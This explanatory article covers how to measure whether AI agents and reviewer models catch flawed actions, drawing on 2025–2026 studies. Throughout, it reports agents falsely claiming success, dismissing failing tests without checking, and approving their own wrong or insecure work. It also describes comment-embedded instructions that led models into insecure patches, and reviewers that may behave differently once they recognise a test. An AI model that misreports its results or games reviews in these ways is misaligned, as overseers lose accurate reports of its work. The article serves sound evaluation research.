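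Agents that control robots check their work much less. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming success, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 70.9%. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its own that way. A fresh model that saw only the last images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so in most cases the agent had the evidence it needed to recognise its failure.

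Some agents judge their own work much better. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra's report of success or failure matched an independent verifier's verdict in 68 of 75 attempts. Two systems built on Claude Opus matched it in 50 and 42, partly because they more often ended without a report. Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, compared with 34% and 27% for the Opus systems.

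### When the agent's tests repeat its mistake

Agents usually write the tests they run on their own work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages and used hidden tests to check each stage. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, only slightly more than the 50.4% of all stages that passed them.

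A passing test run also did little to separate correct work from incorrect work. Of the 2,630 stages, 1,304 failed the hidden tests. If a passing last test run counts as an approval, the agents approved about 70% of the incorrect stages and 77% of the correct ones. That gap of seven percentage points is close to the zero expected from a reviewer who approves at random.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found a similar result in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* when they sampled transcripts of 300 wrong and 300 correct submissions from five models' work on a series of coding requests. The last test run had passed in 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the correct ones.

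Tests don't catch errors when they contain the same misunderstanding as the code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in 28.5% of the failed engineering simulations it analyses. In one, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the results its tests expected. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five benchmark checks.

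The agents often had the information needed to write a better test. *FeatureArc* reports its first author's review of 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, a written specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the code got wrong. In 12 more, the behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. Missing information explains few of these errors, if any.

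A failing test doesn't guarantee that the agent will change anything either. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent dismissed the failure as old or unrelated. It had confirmed this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages. An evaluator who counts every failing test as a flag will overstate how often review stops an error.

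Models can still approve most of their own wrong work when asked for a separate verdict. Cuadron and Gupta also asked ten models to accept or reject finished code, without revealing who had written it. The models could write and run tests. The code each model reviewed included 109 of its own wrong solutions, each paired with a correct solution it had written for the same request. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong solutions and rejected 14–34% of their own correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong solutions. These rates apply only to requests that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because only those could supply a pair.

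### Self-grades in long-running loops

A coding agent can at least run its program to check its work, but when the goal is to attract customers, there may be no evidence of success until the change goes live. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website's signup pages to increase signups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access counted signups from a fixed group of simulated visitors.

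In all 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its edit was an improvement. In 56% of them, the number of signups stayed the same or fell. If each claim counts as an approval, the approval rate and the rubber-stamp rate were both 100%.

In one run, the first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from customers, an email box and a named testimonial. It described each as an improvement, but signups fell by 6, 1 and 6 respectively.

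In 18 of the cycles, Park and Choi used the agent's own claim to decide whether an edit went live. All 18 edits went live, and average signups fell from a peak of 95.0 to 76.7 by the end. But the software accepted any edit that came with a rationale, so all 18 were almost certain to go live. The agent never had to judge the edit in a separate step, so this is evidence about self-grades and only indirectly about self-review.

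In another 18 cycles, a stronger model reviewed each edit. It could read the complete files and its own earlier verdicts, and it was told to reject an edit unless the evidence supported it. It approved 40% of the edits that didn't help and 63% of those that did. The researchers then tried a control task with written requirements, including a form, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Here the same reviewer approved every useful edit and rejected every useless one. It had apparently failed on the signup task because nothing in the files showed how visitors would respond. Accepting the agent's own claims still let every useless edit through on the control task, even though the agent had the requirements.

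This was a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement. The simulator's assumptions about visitors also determine which edits count as harmful. The idea for the experiment came from a real consumer website, where an agent had graded its own work for about six weeks. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. That case had no comparison group, so it can't show that self-grading caused the stagnation.

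### The 2023 Blocksworld study of GPT-4

An agent that revises its work until it approves it creates a different measurement problem. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and reviewed each plan in a separate prompt. If it rejected a plan, it received the criticism and wrote another, for up to 15 rounds.

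VAL then labelled 55 of the final plans valid and the other 45 invalid. GPT-4 had approved 54 of the valid plans (98%) and 38 of the invalid ones (84%). It solved 40 problems with no review, 55 when it reviewed its own plans, and 88 when VAL reviewed them.

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so every run that ended before the limit ended in an approval, and the 92% is not its approval rate for first proposals. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds, so GPT-4 reviewed about 348 plans and approved 92 of them, or 26%.

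The paper doesn't report how many first plans GPT-4 approved, and the averages allow a wide range. If the eight runs without an approval lasted all 15 rounds, they account for 120 of the 348 plans. The other 92 runs then contain 228 plans, of which GPT-4 rejected 136. It could have approved as many as 82 first plans, if those rejections all fell in ten long runs, or none, if each of the 92 runs had at least one.

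The 84% rubber-stamp rate has the same limitation, because it covers only final plans. GPT-4 also rejected about 248 earlier plans, which the paper does not label as valid or invalid. If all of them were invalid, GPT-4 approved 38 of about 293 invalid plans, or 13%. Labelling every plan with VAL and reporting the first plans separately would have settled both questions.

GPT-4's results are also weak evidence of what later models can do with better instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% by having the model review its own work, checking the conditions for each move in turn.

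### The bias from labelling only executed actions

An evaluator could later run VAL on GPT-4's rejected plans, but in ordinary logs a rejected cancellation has no result to label because it never ran. The evaluator can count how many approved actions went wrong, but not how many rejected ones would have.

Banks face the same problem when they test a credit model on past customers, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the selective labels problem and notes that results for approved applicants misrepresent the model's accuracy for all applicants.

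Checking only some verdicts can cause what medicine calls verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a blood test is above a threshold, so they don't know how many men below it have the disease. Leaving out the patients without a biopsy makes the blood test appear to catch more disease than it does, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. For agents the bias is reversed, because most approved actions are labeled but only a few rejected ones are. If an evaluator leaves out the unlabeled actions, the reviewer will appear to catch fewer flaws and raise fewer false alarms than it does.

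Two different reviewers can produce identical records of executed actions. Suppose each reviews 1,000 proposals and approves 900, of which 45 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved proposals | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong among those approved | 45 | 45 |
| Rejected proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong among those rejected | 60 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 57% | 10% |

Reviewer B does no better than rejecting 10% of proposals at random. Only the labels for rejected proposals reveal the difference.

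The remedy is to draw random samples of both approved and rejected proposals and label each one by replay, or by asking an expert where replay isn't possible. The evaluator then scales each sample up to the size of its group:

catch rate = *Rq* / (*Rq* + *Ap*)

*R* is the number of rejected proposals, *q* the share of the rejected sample that is wrong, *A* the number of approved proposals, and *p* the share of the approved sample that is wrong.

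Suppose reviewer A rejects 100 proposals and approves 900. An evaluator labels 50 of the rejected proposals and finds 30 wrong, then labels 200 of the approved ones and finds 10 wrong. Scaling each sample to its full group gives an estimated 60 wrong proposals among the rejected and 45 among the approved, for an estimated catch rate of 60 out of 105, or 57%. Pooling the samples without scaling would give 30 out of 40, or 75%, because the evaluator sampled half of the rejected proposals but less than a quarter of the approved ones.

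Most of the uncertainty comes from the approved sample. Finding ten wrong proposals among 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 2.7% to 9.0%, or 25 to 81 missed flaws. Even if the figure of 60 caught flaws were exact, the catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. Statistical corrections can't make up for having so few missed flaws in the sample, and the medical simulation study found them inadequate when a test misses few cases. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore use most of it to label approved proposals, even though rejected ones yield more flaws per label.

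## Planting flawed actions to test the reviewer

A good agent makes few mistakes, so even a large sample of its labelled work may contain too few missed flaws to measure a catch rate. To make up for this shortage, an evaluator can take a sound proposal, make it wrong in one known way and submit both versions to the review.

Software testers have used the same idea since the 1970s. Harlan Mills, in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972), proposed adding known errors to a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real errors remained. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) described mutation testing, in which the tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and counts how many fail at least one test. If most pass, the tests check very little. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed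 Reasoning* (2026) reports using mutation testing on a language model that judges other models' reasoning about software vulnerabilities. The researchers put known errors into valid reasoning and measured how many the judge found.

### Building one pair

Suppose the airline agent has cancelled a ticket and must refund the customer $212. The rules require refunds to go to the original payment card, which ends in 4471. The agent proposes `send_refund(reservation="K7Q2", amount=212, card="4471")`, and a replay in a test copy of the database confirms the call is correct. The evaluator saves it as the matched sound copy, then makes a flawed copy by changing the card to 9038, which belongs to another customer.

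Next, the evaluator runs the altered call in a fresh copy of the database and checks that the money reaches the wrong card. Some edits look harmful but have no effect. Mutation testers call these equivalent mutants. A tool's reply is not enough to rule them out, because some tools report success without doing the work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists examples from benchmarks. In AgentDojo, which includes a simulated bank, the tool for editing a scheduled payment ignores an instruction to stop the payment recurring, but still reports that it has updated the payment. An evaluator who planted that instruction and trusted the reply would record it as a flaw even though it had no effect.

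The surrounding text can also reveal the flaw. If the agent has just told the customer that the refund will go to card 4471, and the planted action sends it to a different card, the reviewer can catch the error by comparing the two lines, without looking up who paid. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes planting wrong physics in a specification and also editing any explanatory text that named the affected quantity, so that an isolated contradiction could not expose the defect. For the refund, the evaluator should also change the agent's message to match the planted action, or keep the contradictory version as a separate, easier test.

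The evaluator then submits the two versions in separate sessions, with the same prompt and at the same point in the conversation as a live review. The harness records each verdict and reason but runs neither call. The evaluator has to make the change before the review. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports changing an argument after the model wrote the call and just before the call ran, for example replacing London with Manchester. That method tests whether an agent notices a strange result, since the agent could not reject the altered call before it ran.

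A reviewer that flags 9038 and approves 4471 has told the two apart, but perhaps by a shortcut, such as flagging any card that isn't the customer's default. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, guarded against shortcuts with extra controls. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. For each flawed answer, the researchers wrote three correct ones:

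- one cited the newer standard
- one cited the old standard, but for a date before the replacement existed
- one cited a different old standard, which a newer one had updated without replacing.

In a pilot, the second control showed that one model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. The equivalent control for the refund uses a customer who paid with card 9038 and should be refunded to that card.

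### Choosing flaws the agent would make

The table gives an example of five kinds of error that agents make with actions like these.

| Kind of flaw | Sound proposal | Planted flaw | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Cancels the trip the customer named | Cancels the customer's other trip | The wrong trip is cancelled in the test database |
| Wrong argument | Sets the bag total to two, as requested | Sets it to three | The total and the fee differ from the request |
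| Missing precondition | Refunds a ticket after cancelling it | Refunds a ticket that is still valid | The database shows a refund and a live ticket |
| Policy breach | Cancels a refundable fare | Cancels a fare that the rules say cannot be cancelled | A rule check on the fare type |
| Irreversible step without confirmation | Cancels after the customer agrees | Cancels after the customer has only asked about the fee | An expert finds no agreement in the conversation |

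In the last row, the evaluator changes the conversation and keeps the call the same in both versions. The evaluator decides how often to use each kind of flaw based on the errors the agent made in its labelled work.

Flaws of the same kind can differ greatly in how hard they are to catch. A refund to a stranger's card is easy to spot. A refund to the customer's own second card is harder, because the card is on the right account and only the payment record shows the mistake. If a reviewer catches 95% of the easy version and 35% of the hard one, its overall catch rate is 89% when nine tenths of the test cases are easy and 41% when one tenth are. Evaluators should report the catch rate for each kind and difficulty separately.

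How hard a flaw is to catch also depends on what else the reviewer receives. When Shah and colleagues gave their judges both the old standard and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 flawed citations. When they added a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, the model caught 1. When they also warned that the record might omit replacements, it caught 22. A test should therefore give the reviewer exactly the material it receives in the live review.

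Making planted errors realistic is harder. Mutation testing assumes what DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward called the coupling effect, that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch most complex ones. This may not hold for agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people identify as the decisive error often comes after the agent has written the wrong belief into its plan. If the airline agent wrongly notes early on that card 9038 paid for the ticket, its later messages and calls will all be consistent with that mistake. But if the card is swapped only in the final call, the earlier messages and calls will still show the correct one.

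Real runs often contain evidence against the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A planted flaw with a contradiction nearby can therefore be realistic, but evaluators should base the amount of such evidence on real failures. They should also test the reviewer on some real, labelled errors, because reviewers are often worse at detecting the agent's own flaws than planted ones. *ARE* (2025) describes testing an automated verifier on both kinds of data. The verifier's developers first used correct runs with edits known to preserve or break them, then added 450 hand-labelled runs because the edited ones might not resemble what an agent would do.

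### TrajAD's automatically built anomalies

One way to make planted flaws more realistic is to plant an error and write the rest of the run to follow from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this automatically in *TrajAD*. They started with 37,625 recorded agent runs on reasoning, maths, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and kept the 34,436 whose reasoning a validator model judged sound. They then changed a step in each run, usually in the middle, and had a language model write the remaining steps to be consistent with the error.

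The planted flaws fall into three groups of about equal size. In the first, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool, and the task fails. In the second, it completes the task but wastes steps on loops and detours. In the third, it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. The process produced 31,742 flawed runs, each paired with its original run.

The correctness labels come from the edits themselves, because a language model, not a real environment, produced what happened next. Human annotators reviewed 500 samples and agreed with the labeled error type in 96.2% of them and the labeled location in 94.5%. This is a reasonable check for a dataset of this size, but replaying each refund, as in the example above, would be more reliable.

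The two runs in a pair match only up to the changed step. After that, the language model writes the flawed run's ending, while the sound run keeps its original one. A detector could learn to tell the endings apart by their style. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these pairs, its recall (the equivalent of a catch rate) rose from 69.0% to 82.5%, but some of that gain may come from style. Having the same language model rewrite the sound run's ending would remove this cue.

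### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

Liu and colleagues report precision, the share of flags that are right, but this can't replace a false-alarm rate because it depends on the share of proposals that are flawed. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws and flags 20% of sound proposals. Its flags are right 80% of the time if half of the proposals are flawed, as in their dataset, but only about 8% of the time if one in 50 is flawed.

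The simplest combined measure is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which averages zero for a reviewer that rejects at random. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* on 637 pairs built from the recorded work of a personal-assistant agent. They planted 13 kinds of flaw, including skipped actions, false claims of success and unrequested messages to outsiders. The table shows four of the systems they tested, including their own, Sauron. All four ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

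| System | What it can inspect | Flaws caught | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | final state and record of actions | 97% | 2% | +95 points |
| Autorubric with the record | final response and record of actions | 84% | 13% | +71 points |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | files and record of actions | 78% | 42% | +36 points |
| Autorubric | final response only | 51% | 68% | −17 points |

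Agent-as-a-Judge had almost as high a catch rate as Autorubric with the record, but it raised three times as many false alarms. Without the record, Autorubric did worse than chance. All three setups used the same underlying model, so a low catch rate may reflect the evidence and procedure more than the model's ability.

A verifier that answered yes to every question would still score above zero. In one kind of flaw, an outside service fails and the verifier must say whether the agent attempted the action. The right answer is yes for both versions, so this verifier would score 1 on that kind and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 0.08. Another system, Archipelago, also scored 0.08, so it did no better overall than a fixed answer. Evaluators can avoid this by using only pairs whose two versions call for different verdicts.

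### Separating ability from readiness to flag

The difference between the two rates depends on both how well the reviewer distinguishes flawed from sound proposals and how readily it flags proposals in general. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the reviewer flags the proposal when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Flawed proposals give more evidence on average, but some sound proposals give more than some flawed ones.

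Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a lower value means that the reviewer flags more readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

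The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer that catches 84% of flaws with 50% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1 and a *c* of about −0.5. One that catches 69% with 31% false alarms also has a d′ of about 1, but its *c* is 0. The two reviewers distinguish flawed from sound proposals equally well, but the first flags more proposals. A reviewer that catches 84% with 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and distinguishes them better than either.

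In a real example, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used three prompts to ask models to find flaws in chains of reasoning, including missing steps. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the results for missing steps.

| Prompt | Caught | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Targets missing steps | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

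Listing the types of error made the models much better at distinguishing flawed chains from sound ones. The third prompt produced the highest catch rate, but it did so because it made the models more likely to flag chains in general, and d′ fell. A developer who looked only at catch rate would choose the third prompt and get false alarms on half of the sound chains.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite, so evaluators usually add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of proposals before dividing. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies this correction to both rates. The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for flawed and sound proposals. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that allows the spreads to differ, but fitting it requires results at several thresholds, for example from confidence ratings.

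### What a detailed account of checking does to a reviewer

Agents often describe the checks they have made before proposing an action. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test whether such descriptions make a reviewer more likely to approve a flawed proposal or more suspicious of a sound one.

The researchers wrote 19 tasks in which a customer asks for a restaurant that meets several requirements, such as a low price and good service. An assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets every requirement or one that violates exactly one of them. The reviewer also sees customer reviews, which always include one that reveals the violation. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work across four levels, from no account to a step-by-step walkthrough with a claim to have double-checked the critical requirement. They also varied whether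 each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described.

The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. None reviewed its own recommendation. Each judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. The table shows the combined results without restaurant labels.

| Account shown | Caught | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
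|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The reviewers caught nearly every error regardless of what the assistant claimed, but false alarms rose by 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts lowered the reviewers' threshold for rejection but barely changed their sensitivity.

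The rise in false alarms is well supported. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.63, calculated by task). The effect varied widely between models. Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two Claude models rose by 8 and 11 points, which could be chance.

About 60% of the false alarms came with a complaint that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the customer reviews eliminated this complaint. Even with the labels, Gemma's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 30% as the account grew longer, and Qwen's rose from 25% to 65%.

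The evidence for unchanged sensitivity is weaker, because the errors were easy to catch. Each row covers about 285 flawed recommendations. The reviewers missed about four without an account and none with the longest one, so the d′ of 2.68 depends on the correction for a 100% catch rate. A single miss would have reduced it to about 2.3. The study shows that a confident account doesn't make these models ignore clear evidence, but the result might differ for errors that are harder to find.

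In self-review, the reviewer usually sees its own account of the checks it made. The evaluator should therefore include that account with both copies of the refund call or with neither. If only one copy has it, the account alone could change the verdict.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

A catch should count only if the reviewer's reason identifies what the evaluator changed. A reviewer may flag the refund to card 9038 but give the amount as the reason. The harness would stop the call even though the reviewer missed the planted flaw, and an agent acting on the feedback might change the amount and send the money to the same wrong card.

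In Chen and colleagues' study, reviewers named the requirement that the recommendation violated in 98.1% of their catches. Although they also rejected a lot of correct work, their reasons show that they had nearly always found the planted error rather than caught it by rejecting indiscriminately.

Verdicts and reasons don't always agree so closely. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports planting 553 faults in research records and giving the same evidence to an ordinary program and two language-model judges. The program found all 553, while the judges found 342 and 319. On the 447 records that both judges completed, the one with a calculator ranked higher on faults found (318 against 307) but lower on correct verdicts (383 against 415).

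The false-alarm rate also depends on which reasons for a complaint are counted. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed Shah and colleagues' 48 answers that cited the current standard, it complained about 19 of them, but never that the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 40% counting every complaint and 0% counting only complaints about the planted kind of error. An operator who has to deal with every flag needs the 40% figure, while an evaluator studying that kind of error needs the 0% figure. The evaluator should also read the unexpected complaints, because some may reveal a real flaw in a proposal that was supposed to be sound.

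Asking the reviewer to locate the error can partly substitute for scoring its reasons. Liu and colleagues found that models could appear to locate up to 71.5% of errors but were often guessing the step number. When they also required the description of the error to match, the untrained models scored below 10%. That requirement may be too strict, because it measures text overlap, so a correct description in different words could fail. For the refund, it would be fairer to accept any reason that identifies the wrong card as the error.

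### How many flaws to plant

If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted flaws, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes at the same catch rate.

| Flaws planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many flaws. A hundred flaws are enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one that approves nearly everything. But if the evaluator divides them into five kinds of 20, a measured catch rate of 60% for policy breaches could reflect a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%.

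Measuring the false-alarm rate often takes a larger sample than measuring the catch rate, because most live proposals are sound. A reviewer that approves all 100 sound copies could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Among 1,000 live proposals, 20 of them flawed, that would mean about 39 false alarms, nearly two for every flaw. Sound proposals are easy to add because they need no editing.

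Like actions from the same run, flaws planted in the same proposal are not independent, so the evaluator should group the results by original proposal. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had thousands of verdicts but only 19 tasks.

An evaluator who compares two reviewers should test both on the same flaws. The comparison then depends on the flaws that one catches and the other misses. Shah and colleagues calculated that with 24 flaws, at least six had to change from caught to missed, and none the other way, to reach the usual 5% significance level. The choice of flaws also affects the result. When they added an incomplete record, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1 of its 11 catches in the pilot and 8 of 17 in the main study. Most of that difference came from the choice of citations.

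### When the reviewer recognises a test

A reviewer that detects that it is being tested may check more carefully than usual, which would inflate its catch rate. It might also approve a flawed refund because it infers that no real money will move. The measured catch rate could therefore be too high or too low.

The prompt is the most obvious cue. Chen and colleagues told their reviewers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence. That instruction is reasonable, but the results may not apply to a live system whose prompt lacks it. In the electrochemical study, the agent received ordinary building instructions and no hint that the specification contained a defect.

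The proposals can also contain cues that the refund is artificial, such as a card number of 0000, a customer called Test User or an unusually formatted call. The evaluator can check for such cues by showing both copies to another model, without the payment record or the airline's rules, and asking which one was edited. Without that information, the model should be right about half the time. If it does much better, the edit has left traces that the reviewer could also use.

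The proportion of flawed proposals matters if the reviewer can remember earlier reviews. In a long conversation where every second action is wrong, the reviewer may come to expect errors. Making flaws rare avoids this, but at one flaw in 50, planting 100 takes 5,000 reviews. If each review starts in a fresh session, the reviewer can't see the proportion, so equal numbers of flawed and sound copies are fine.

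The evaluator should also search the reviewer's reasons for remarks about tests or simulations and report those cases separately, though a reviewer may recognise a test without mentioning it. As another check, the evaluator can compare how often the reviewer approves similar sound proposals in the test and in live use. If it approves 98% of them in live use but only 80% in the test, something about the test has changed its behaviour, and its catch rate probably won't carry over to live use.

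## Why reviewers treat planted flaws and their own flaws differently

A catch rate measured on planted flaws can greatly overstate how many real errors a review will stop. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a system that scores a model's answers to database questions and withholds the doubtful ones. The researchers planted 480 errors in correct answers. Where an error changed the database query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to fit. For the kinds of error that only a language-model judge could find, the system withheld 70–90% of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself.

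Even 43.7% overstates how well the system did, because it also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers before anyone had altered them. On real errors, it did only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

One likely reason is that planted flaws go into work the agent got right, so it probably knows enough to see what is wrong with the altered version. An agent's own flaws tend to occur where its knowledge or attention failed. If it misread the fare rule when it proposed a cancellation, it may misread the rule again when it reviews that proposal.

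### Who wrote the action and where it appears

In a typical test, the evaluator also pastes the proposal into a new conversation, whereas in a live review it may appear in the reviewer's own earlier turn. Tests therefore need to separate the effect of who wrote the flaw from the effect of where the proposal appears.

| | In the reviewer's own earlier turn | In a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| **Own flaw** | Live self-review in the same conversation | Live self-review in a separate call |
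| **Planted flaw** | Transcript that the evaluator has edited | Typical test item |

A typical test item differs from live self-review in the same conversation both in who wrote the text and in whether it appears in the assistant's turn. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests that each difference has its own effect. It reports that models' next-word predictions were less spread out (had lower entropy) when they read their own text than when they read another model's, and that entropy was lower still when the text was in the assistant's turn. These results show that models process their own text differently, but they don't show that models approve it more readily.

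### Ten models rating their own work

In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues reported tests of ten models on four datasets, two of code patches and two of computer-use tasks such as handling email. A model rated an action in the same response that produced it, in the next turn, or in a fresh context where the action appeared in the user's message.

In one dataset, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated each patch's correctness out of 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches were correct. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

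When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, it ranked them in the wrong order 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively. The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of incorrect patches more than its ratings of correct ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would have left the order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. A developer therefore can't correct this just by requiring a higher rating for approval.

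For the second code dataset, the researchers hid instructions to do something insecure in code comments, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when they appeared as the model's own work. Every patch was insecure, so this is a fivefold rise in the rubber-stamp rate. But there were no sound patches for comparison, so the rise could also mean that the models were more willing to approve any patch. The AUROC results are better evidence that the models had become worse at telling good work from bad.

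Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Differences this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

When a model reviewed a patch in a fresh context, telling it that it or another model had written the patch typically changed its average rating by no more than half a point. A developer who tests for the bias by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt will therefore probably miss it. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

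Fixed test examples can also hide the problem. Researchers call text that a model produced itself on-policy and other text off-policy. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the next-turn and same-response formats. A developer who tested a reviewer only on off-policy patches like these would conclude that the format made no difference. However, in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios prepared in advance, ratings shifted even though the models hadn't chosen the actions.

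These tasks were short and lacked the long conversations that real agents accumulate. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the size of the bias may differ in current models.

### The same error in two places

A reviewer may miss an error because it cannot recognise it or because it did not check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. Suppose a user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the user's message ends with "The answer is 3." In the other, the model's own reply begins with that sentence, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it clearly knew the answer.

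Tsui measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

On 1,313 school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the user's turn contained the faulty working and 65.5% of the time when its own turn did. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. 0% means position makes no difference, and 100% means the model never corrects the error in its own turn.

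Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average share of errors these models corrected.

| Problems | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
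| Harder maths | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The effect of "Wait" is strong evidence that the models were often able to correct the error but didn't. But every item contains an error, so these results don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The models also weren't told to review their work. A model could stop during its own turn, but it had to reply to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation. A self-review step does include a request to check, which might work much as "Wait" does.

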